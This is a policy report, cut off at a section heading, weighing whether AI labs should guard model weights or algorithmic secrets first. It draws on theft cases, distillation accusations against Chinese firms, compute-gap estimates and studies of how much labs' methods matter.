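Short catch-up times reduce the value of stealing secret training methods as well as weights, and often reduce it by more. Suppose an open-weight model will match the leader in nine months. Someone who steals the leader's weights on the first day can use them for all nine months, while someone who steals a training method and needs five months to build a model with it has only four left. This assumes the method is useful for only one model. If it also improves the next two or three, it may be more valuable to steal than the weights.

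The thief can also gain time by stealing a model before its release. Someone who stole Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic's staff had access to it would have gained another six weeks. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the models labs use internally are the real target. It adds that a stolen internal model could help the thief do AI research, which would keep the theft valuable after other models had caught up.

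Ageing makes a model easier to defend in one way. Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it, so the cheaper a model becomes to recreate, the less security it takes to meet that standard. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and few states would spend that much to steal a model they could soon reproduce for $20 million. A state might still do so if it urgently needed the model for a war, so the cost of recreating a model is only a rough guide to how much security it needs.

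### When running the model is the main expense

Toby Ord (2025) raises a different objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. A developer can get better answers by spending more compute on training or on inference, which means letting the finished model work longer on each question. If inference makes up most of the cost of using a leading model, a thief who steals the weights avoids only the smaller part of that cost.

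Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considers a scenario in which the compute used for training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the compute used for each task grows a hundredfold. Ord's rule of thumb for comparing the two, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), is

effective increase = increase in pre-training + 0.7 × increase in inference

Increasing inference a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, therefore improves the model about as much as increasing training compute 25-fold, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. But someone who steals the weights has to pay for the extra inference on every task, just as the lab does. On a fixed number of chips, they could also do only a hundredth as many tasks as they could if the lab had achieved the same improvement through training.

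Meanwhile, the saving on training shrinks. Ord estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by about a factor of four each year, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, would cost about $20 million to reproduce after one year and $5 million after two.

The calculation depends heavily on training having levelled off. When Ord wrote, unnamed employees of leading labs were reporting disappointing results from larger pre-training runs. Around the same time, Brundage expected training runs to reach billions of dollars. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions, which suggests that training did not plateau at GPT-4's level, although development costs include much more than the final training run.

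Labs can also spend the extra inference during training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, used a slow search through possible moves to improve on its first guesses, then trained on the results to make better first guesses, and repeated this many times. If labs train language models in a similar way, the weights will capture much of the benefit of that extra computation, and a thief will get it without having to run the computation. Ord treats this possibility separately and regards its overall consequences as more ambiguous.

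Even if a stolen model is expensive to run, the thief may not have to run it for long. The Cipher Brief points out that DeepSeek used distillation to transfer the reasoning ability of its large R1 model to smaller ones. A thief could do the same with a stolen model, paying the high running cost only while generating the training data and much less afterwards to run the smaller model. The smaller model would probably be less capable.

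Ord's argument also applies mainly to someone who wants to use the model on about the same scale as its legitimate owner. A company serving millions of customers would have to pay for inference on all their questions, but a military hacking unit that needs a dozen software flaws might pay thousands of dollars for each. High inference costs therefore weaken the case for protecting weights first much more when the lab is worried about competitors than when it is worried about a small number of dangerous users.

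### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's Llama in March 2023, and the possible second was a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak seems to have required anyone to break into the developer's systems. Meta had already shared Llama with outside researchers, and Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers was responsible. Both cases fit the advice to keep few copies and let people use the model through an interface.

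No confirmed theft of weights appears to have become public in 2026 either. The copying that has come to light is distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September US agencies accused six China-based companies of running large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

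Rivals that can use distillation may still have reason to steal weights. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. Even if DeepSeek did train R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, which Brundage had not seen conclusively proven, R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. Some thieves may also need the weights themselves, for example to get the underlying base model. The agencies' accusations make it more likely that rivals rely on distillation, but they don't show that it gives rivals everything the weights would. They do show a limit of the weights-first position, since a lab could secure its weights perfectly and still lose some of their value through the answers it sells.

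The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that weights are safe. A state that had stolen a model would probably use it quietly, and the lab might never notice. Brundage observes that a company can also suffer a breach without the public finding out.

The known security failures at leading AI companies have more often involved secrets than model weights. Someone got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. We would expect this from Brundage's argument, since secrets are much easier to take. But these cases could also mean that labs have guarded their secrets too loosely, in which case ordinary precautions might still help.

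## The case for protecting algorithmic secrets first

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the leading labs guarded their algorithmic secrets far too loosely, and that this was a more urgent problem than the security of their weights. The series is mainly about a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts at most intellectual work.

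### Today's research and later models

Aschenbrenner concluded that labs need to protect their algorithmic secrets from states years before they need to protect their weights. He saw little harm in China stealing GPT-4's weights, because a thief could not learn from them alone how to build later models. The weights that most need protecting are those of a future AGI, which he thought could arrive in three or four years. But labs have to work out the methods for such a system well before they train it, so a lab that tightens its security only once its weights become dangerous may already have lost the methods to thieves.

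He believed this research was already under way. Labs were running short of internet text to train on, and he expected them to get past this "data wall" with new methods. The candidates included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and synthetic data, which is training material written by models. A rival with plenty of chips but none of these methods would be unable to get past the data wall.

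Aschenbrenner also estimated how much the secrets were worth. He put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, meaning that the compute needed for a given result falls to roughly a third each year. At that rate, two years of progress are equivalent to having ten times as many chips, and four years to having 100 times as many. Because he expected American labs to be years ahead by default, he valued keeping their secrets at 10 to 100 times more compute. He estimated that US export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs by perhaps a factor of three, so leaking one year of algorithmic progress could cancel out their effect.

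Aschenbrenner's argument is about which protection has to be ready sooner. A lab could accept all of it and still spend more on securing its weights than on securing its algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner also wanted labs to start work on weight security immediately, because it requires new hardware and data centres that take years to develop. The scenario that worried him most was the theft of a model that could automate AI research.

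### One model or every later model

Algorithmic secrets are also valuable because they can be reused. Someone who steals a better training method can use it in every model they train from then on and adapt it to their own hardware, while someone who steals weights gets only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that this makes certain insights more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model, though they take no position on what labs should protect.

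A training method can also stay useful long after the models first built with it. Developers still use the attention mechanism that Google researchers published in 2017, though the models from that year are obsolete. A thief's advantage from a stolen method usually ends when competitors learn it too. If that takes only a few months, the thief's head start lasts a few months, though it may apply to more than one model.

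All this depends on the thief having the compute, data and engineers to use the method. China has the engineers but is short of chips. David Feith, a former US official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Congress that Huawei may produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026 (Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*). This shortage makes efficient methods especially valuable to Chinese labs, because a method that cuts the compute needed for training to a third is worth as much to them as tripling their chips. The shortage also leaves them less compute for the experiments needed to get a stolen method working.

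Some algorithmic secrets take very little compute to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving a finished model or getting better answers from it. Open-weight models are now good enough that a small group could steal such a technique and apply it without training a model from scratch. This weakens one argument for protecting weights first, which is that criminals and other small groups have little use for algorithmic secrets.

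### Secrecy measured in kilobytes

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted how well AI labs would protect themselves. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over a few years. The forecast split RAND's security levels into separate scales for weights and secrets, more than a year before RAND published its own scale for insights.

To measure secrecy, Dean imagines ranking all of a lab's sensitive information from the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, or around 1,700 words. A lab reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of preventing the matching class of attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of this text, about a paragraph. To reach the same level for weights, the lab needs a 95% chance of preventing the theft of a leading model's weights in under two months.

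Dean assumes that those weights take up 2 terabytes, two billion times as much data as the paragraph. (The forecast gives the ratio as about a million, apparently by mistake.) The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a lab fails the secrecy test if it loses a tenth of the material but fails the weights test only if it loses the whole file. If the thief had to take all 10 kilobytes, the weights would still be 200 million times larger.

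A more serious problem is that a kilobyte of text may not be very useful by itself. Some insights can be explained in a few sentences, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A rival who read a paragraph about one of these pipelines might learn what to try but still have most of the work to do.

The number of people who know the secrets probably matters more than the size of the secrets in bytes. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company had fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory, and expected about 2,000 to have such access through 2026. Dean also assumed that 0.5% of these people were passing information to the other side, based roughly on the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project. The share would peak at 1% in 2026, or about 20 employees.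 An attacker might not need any of them, since Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner could be enough.

The obvious remedy is to tell fewer people. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of employees need to know the key implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. Then a group of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one compromised person, and a group of 30 has a 26% chance. This would be a large improvement, but a lab has many secrets, and each needs its own group of 30, so the lab would still lose some of them.

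Dean expected American labs to need until 2028 to protect their secrets against the most capable states, even with far fewer staff and with AI systems doing much of the surveillance. Dean expected them to reach the same level of protection for weights around the end of 2027. If Aschenbrenner is right that secrets need this protection years earlier than weights, labs would be securing them in the wrong order.

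### Whether trading firms are a fair comparison

Aschenbrenner responds to people who think secrets are impossible to keep by pointing to quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which make money from mathematical strategies that competitors want to copy. Several people told him they could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to reduce their firm's edge to about zero, yet these firms stay profitable. If they can protect secrets that small, AI labs should be able to protect theirs too.

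This evidence is second-hand, and trading firms do have disputes over leaks. In April 2024, Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking a valuable options strategy. The parties settled that December, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. Still, the comparison suggests that a company can stay ahead for years even when its secrets are compact and its competitors want to hire its employees.

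AI labs would have a harder time protecting secrets the way trading firms do. Trading firms often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, by which time some of what they know is out of date. That would work well for AI secrets that quickly lose their value, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Trading firms also don't have to publish papers to attract researchers, or sell a product that outsiders can study for clues.

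Aschenbrenner claims only that precautions like those of secretive hedge funds would help against ordinary economic espionage. He thinks labs would need the government's help to vet staff and secure buildings against a determined state, and that this would be worth the slower research. The hedge fund comparison therefore supports cheap measures such as sharing less and checking who has access, but it provides little evidence about whether the much more expensive upper levels would work.

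### What happened after the forecast

In 2024, Aschenbrenner warned that labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless their security improved. That period ended in mid-2026, when the best Chinese models were probably four to eight months behind the leading American ones. He had also expected the gaps between the leading labs to widen once they stopped publishing their methods, but the gaps between the top American labs have narrowed.

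These results don't refute him, because he expected a lead of years only if labs kept their secrets. Labs were probably at the second or third of RAND's five security levels for most of this period. If the secrets leaked, he would have predicted short lags, and better security might have preserved a much longer lead.

The other reading is that the secrets were never worth that much, because rivals could find the same methods or others that worked about as well. Reasoning models give this some support. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and OpenAI used it to build o1-preview. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on how it trained the model. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the method. But this advance was unusually easy to notice, so rivals may not find subtler methods as quickly.

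A rough calculation also suggests that the methods Chinese labs currently lack would help them less than a tenfold increase in compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year and growth in training compute at about fivefold, so leading models' "effective compute" grows about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a lag of four to eight months is a gap of roughly 2.5 to 6 times. That gap includes the effect of the Chinese labs' shortage of chips, so the share due to secret methods should be smaller still. The calculation doesn't estimate how large the gap would have been without leaks. It could also understate the current gap, since copying a stronger model's answers can make a model look better than its developer's own methods would allow.

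Copying capabilities from other labs' models is a third possible explanation for the short lags. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, Chinese labs could have stayed close without stealing any training methods, and a lab that had guarded its methods perfectly would still have lost much of its lead.

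Labs would then have reason to spend more on stopping distillation, possibly at the expense of protecting both weights and secrets. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, warned the Senate Judiciary Committee against focusing too much on distillation, because some measures against it could draw resources away from countering other important threats. She favoured measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

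A default lead of years looks too optimistic, at least for methods whose results rivals can easily observe. Aschenbrenner may still have been right that secrets were leaking. Testing that claim would require evidence of the leaks themselves, because rivals could have caught up this quickly with or without them.

### Thefts on the public record

The best-documented insider case is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer arrested in March 2024. Aschenbrenner thought there were probably many more such cases. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. During this time, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another.

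A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The sentence was one day short of a year in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing when the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

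Ding's case is good evidence that secrets are easy to take. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding took thousands of pages from a company that Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any leading lab. The case is much weaker evidence that stolen secrets help rivals catch up. Most of the material concerned Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and had little to do with the training methods that worried Aschenbrenner. Ding told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but the public record of the case doesn't show that he did.

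American labs have accused each other too. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its former researchers, alleging that Li had admitted to stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, noting that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time but no misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

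xAI tried again and lost in June, this time without permission to amend its complaint. The judge held that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. The ruling did not decide whether Li had stolen anything. But it does mean that a lab can't count on the courts to stop competitors from learning through ordinary hiring. If it wants to keep a method from leaving with an employee, it has to limit who learns the method in the first place.

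Apple and OpenAI are also suing each other over trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI's countersuit, filed on 27 November 2026, concerns plans for consumer devices. It is therefore weak evidence of how well labs protect their training methods.

Former officials believe foreign spies are a bigger threat than these cases suggest. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build leading AI models. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. But Defense One's account of the hearing, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), doesn't mention any witness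 citing a specific theft from an AI lab. Feith's example of an insider threat at an AI company, at a later hearing of the same committee, was again Ding.

As with weights, we can't estimate how often thefts happen from the public cases, and intelligence agencies may know of some that they can't discuss. The public cases do show that an insider can take a great deal without much skill, which supports at least the cheaper precautions. None of them shows a rival using a stolen training method to build a better model, and the argument for the expensive precautions depends on how much time such a theft would save.

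## The case that secrecy of either kind buys little

Some people doubt that guarding either asset would change much. They think the leading labs stay ahead mainly because they have more chips, and that the labs' ideas reach rivals within months however well they are guarded. A lab that agreed would keep the cheap precautions and spend the rest of its security budget on compute.

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that keeping ideas secret gives little advantage. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because the materials are scarce and governments can withhold them. AI chips are commercial goods that are much harder to withhold, and the ideas spread through papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. Dotterrer concludes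 that having the compute, skilled people and organisation to use a breakthrough quickly matters more than making it first.

Dotterrer's examples of ideas that spread quickly include the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their inventors published both, so these examples are good evidence of how fast rivals adopt ideas they can read about, but weak evidence about ideas a lab keeps secret.

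### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

If methods contribute little to performance, it doesn't matter much whether they leak. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure their contribution using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

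log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to the share of questions missed. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 69% has log-odds of about 0.79, so ten times as much compute takes a model from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The company effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one developer consistently get better results than others from the same compute. The model effect is whatever remains.

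Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising ten to that power gives the equivalent increase in compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods, for example, had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The largest company effects were those of Nvidia and Microsoft, whose compute was up to 61 times as effective as that of small developers. Mertens and colleagues found the biggest efficiency differences among smaller models, but they also found large differences within companies. Even after they adjusted for compute and release date, a developer's more efficient models could use compute about 41 times as effectively as its less efficient ones.

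The researchers measured each factor's contribution with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models. Company effects explained 14% to 18% by the study's headline estimate, and up to 34% within some groups of major developers' models.

Compute mattered far more for the best models. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The table breaks down the improvement between the two. It also gives the same breakdown for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold.

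| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute would have produced the whole improvement even without better methods. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

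This is good evidence that compute drives progress over several years, but it is less informative about two labs competing at the same time. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and almost any method looks unimportant next to a difference that large. If a leader instead has ten times its rival's compute and methods three times as efficient, the methods account for about a third of the gap between them, measured in orders of magnitude. Between American labs with similar amounts of compute, methods could account for most of the gap.

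The company effect is also an imperfect measure of algorithmic secrets. It includes gains from good data, skilled engineering and the use of other models as teachers. It leaves out secrets a company used in only some of its models, which the equation counts as part of the model effect. Secrets that leaked and spread would count as shared progress, so the study can't show how much of the 7.5-fold shared gain better security would have kept private.

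The results are least certain for the labs with the most to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training compute, so the researchers relied on outside estimates for large closed models. They estimate that OpenAI's methods were four to five times as efficient as DeepSeek's, but the standard error on OpenAI's company effect is nearly as large as the effect itself. Leaving out the most doubtful estimates didn't change the overall pattern.

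The study also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data didn't cover the compute they use while answering. With them included, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although compute remained the biggest factor. The main results therefore leave out reasoning, which was probably the most valuable algorithmic secret of the period.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

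Many Chinese and open-weight developers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay discusses three ways such a company could make up for a tenfold disadvantage: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

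Invention by the trailing labs probably doesn't explain why they catch up so quickly. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced several admired methods. But labs need compute to test ideas, and most of their compute goes on experiments. Richer labs can also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

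Companies can copy new methods quickly, as the spread of reasoning models after o1 showed. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Leaders can also copy from followers, which is especially easy when the followers publish their models.

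Epoch AI's doubts about copying apply mainly to what outsiders can learn from gossip, new employees and public information. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to do most of the work themselves despite what they learn from the leaders. Stolen code, settings and records of failed experiments could replace some of that work, so the limited value of ordinary copying isn't good evidence that theft would help as little.

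Distillation looks like the most useful of the three. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that it can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and by more for a narrow skill such as mathematics. About four billion tokens of output were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude.

A distilled model still has limits. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. Distilled versions scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. Good reasoning across many kinds of task seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to do at its own expense.

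Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, but says the evidence is limited and another breakthrough like reasoning models could change this.

### How large the gap in chips is

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on Huawei's buildings in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, using satellite images, and used the units' cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside.

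The Chinese site appeared to be running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still well below Colossus 2's current capacity.

Comparing single sites could mislead, because China spreads its chips across sites. Cottier and Bye estimate that by August Horinger had used only 11% of the stock of Huawei's main AI chip. But China's total production is also far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be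 only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, put this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly 12 times Horinger's. The rented capacity was expected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast came before a US rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for data centres in five countries that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot is right, a government can delay a rival by several months through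 chip policy alone. A lab can't buy that delay with its security budget, though it can spend the money on more chips of its own.

### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how far ahead of outsiders a lab's employees are. Shlegeris compared having all the private information that an employee of a leading lab would normally get with having a crystal ball that showed everything an outsider would know some months from now. The two seemed equally useful when the crystal ball showed about 2.5 months ahead. Lab employees whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar median answer.

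Shlegeris was estimating how useful inside information is for making AI go well, and a competitor would value it differently. So even if anyone could learn the equivalent by waiting 2.5 months, that doesn't show that most secrets are worth little to a competitor. Shlegeris ranked algorithms and architecture as the least important kind of inside knowledge, below how labs train their models to be safe and what unreleased models can do. Details such as the mix of training data hardly matter for making AI go well, but they could benefit a competitor a great deal. The estimate also leaves out much of what a less well-connected outsider would be missing, because Shlegeris talks to lab employees all the time and occasionally hears what seem to be important leaks.

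Shlegeris also doubts that the labs have many valuable algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. This argument is weaker because, according to a footnote in the same essay, developers probably trained the open models partly by distillation, so the gap in ability understates how far behind their algorithms are.

The history of o1 is also some evidence against the view that secrecy gains a lab little. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI had an early version by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview came out, but 14 months after the early version existed. Rivals caught up much faster once they could see the product. Competition now makes it harder for a lab to hold back a model for so long, although a lab that uses its best models mainly for its own research might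 still do so.

### Distillation gets around both kinds of secrecy

If compute matters more than methods, labs have reason to worry less about secrets and more about weights, since stealing weights spares a thief the cost of training. The case against spending heavily on weight security therefore depends on rivals having an easier way to get much of the same benefit. Distillation may be one, since a lab can't sell its model's answers without showing them to customers.

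The fullest account of September's accusations against six Chinese companies is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say distillation is the "core" of the companies' development strategy and significantly shortens development. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

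The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 at most about six weeks after Fable 5 came out, so it would have had to collect and use the data in that time. Even perfect security for Fable 5's weights and training methods wouldn't have prevented this.

The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still doesn't fit their dates. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which American models DeepSeek used to train which of its own, though it doesn't undermine the general accusation.

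The labs had made similar accusations earlier in the year. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a February memo to a House committee, according to Mahmood's testimony to Congress. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

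The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, speaking for the Chinese embassy, rejected the accusations as an intentional attack on China's progress in AI. GMA Network reported that the embassy had called the White House's April accusations baseless, and that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions about a related State Department cable.

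The American labs have a commercial interest in these accusations, and distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner told the Senate that Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil the major companies' models for research. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has questioned whether distillation is theft. For a lab setting priorities, the legal question matters less than how much distillation helps its rivals.

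In internal discussions in October 2026, DeepSeek researchers apparently estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen to nine months, from about three to six, if distillation became impossible. Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, attributes this estimate to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, and it matches the figure Ahmed reported. It would mean that distillation narrows the gap by three to six months. The estimate is second-hand, but these researchers should know better than most outsiders how much their models depend on distillation.

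Labs can make distillation harder. Parekh reports that, according to Chinese researchers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models contain safeguards against it and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The agencies recommend altering answers in this way, but The Next Web points out that some innocent customers would then get worse answers without knowing why. A lab can also keep its best model private or sell access only to selected customers, but it would lose revenue.

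If measures against distillation work, other kinds of security become more valuable. A rival that can train its own model on a lab's model outputs has less reason to risk stealing the lab's weights or methods. If it can no longer do that, theft becomes one of its few remaining ways to catch up quickly. So even if distillation works well now, a lab can't safely assume that thieves will stay uninterested in its weights and secrets.

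### Why secrets may matter most to labs without much compute

The strongest objection to the compute argument comes from the same evidence. Mertens and colleagues found that company effects contributed little to the best models, but contributed about as much as shared progress did to making small models efficient. So rivals that are short of chips may have the most to gain from stolen methods.

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and methods that are a third as efficient, but gets a fourfold benefit from distillation. The leader then has 10 × 3 ÷ 4, or 7.5, times as much effective compute as the rival. If the rival steals the leader's methods and can use them fully, that factor falls to 2.5. The leader stays ahead, as the compute argument implies, but by much less. These numbers are only illustrative, and the benefits might overlap, because the rival may already have gained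 through distillation some of what it learns from the stolen methods.

A rival with plenty of compute could eventually find many of the same methods by running its own experiments. A rival with less compute can run fewer experiments, so it would probably take longer to find them without help. Its disadvantage may be smaller if it wants only a particular skill. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, company effects mattered somewhat more than they had on general questions.

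Some secrets would be much less useful to a rival with few chips. Epoch AI notes that certain methods, including the transformer, bring greater gains as training compute increases, so the leaders' methods for very large training runs may do little for a company that can't afford one. A lab worried mainly about such rivals would therefore do better to guard the methods that make small models efficient.

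## How many months a theft saves, and what preventing it costs

Whether security is worth its cost depends on how much time a theft saves the thief. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing against a race to build superintelligent AI, a rival with stolen weights could close a technological gap quickly and at minimal cost. But if the gap was only a few months, the rival would soon have closed it without the theft.

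A simple model can put thefts of weights and thefts of secrets on one scale. It is an illustration invented for this report, and several of its inputs are guesses, so it is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for the numbers it produces.

### Two thefts on one scale

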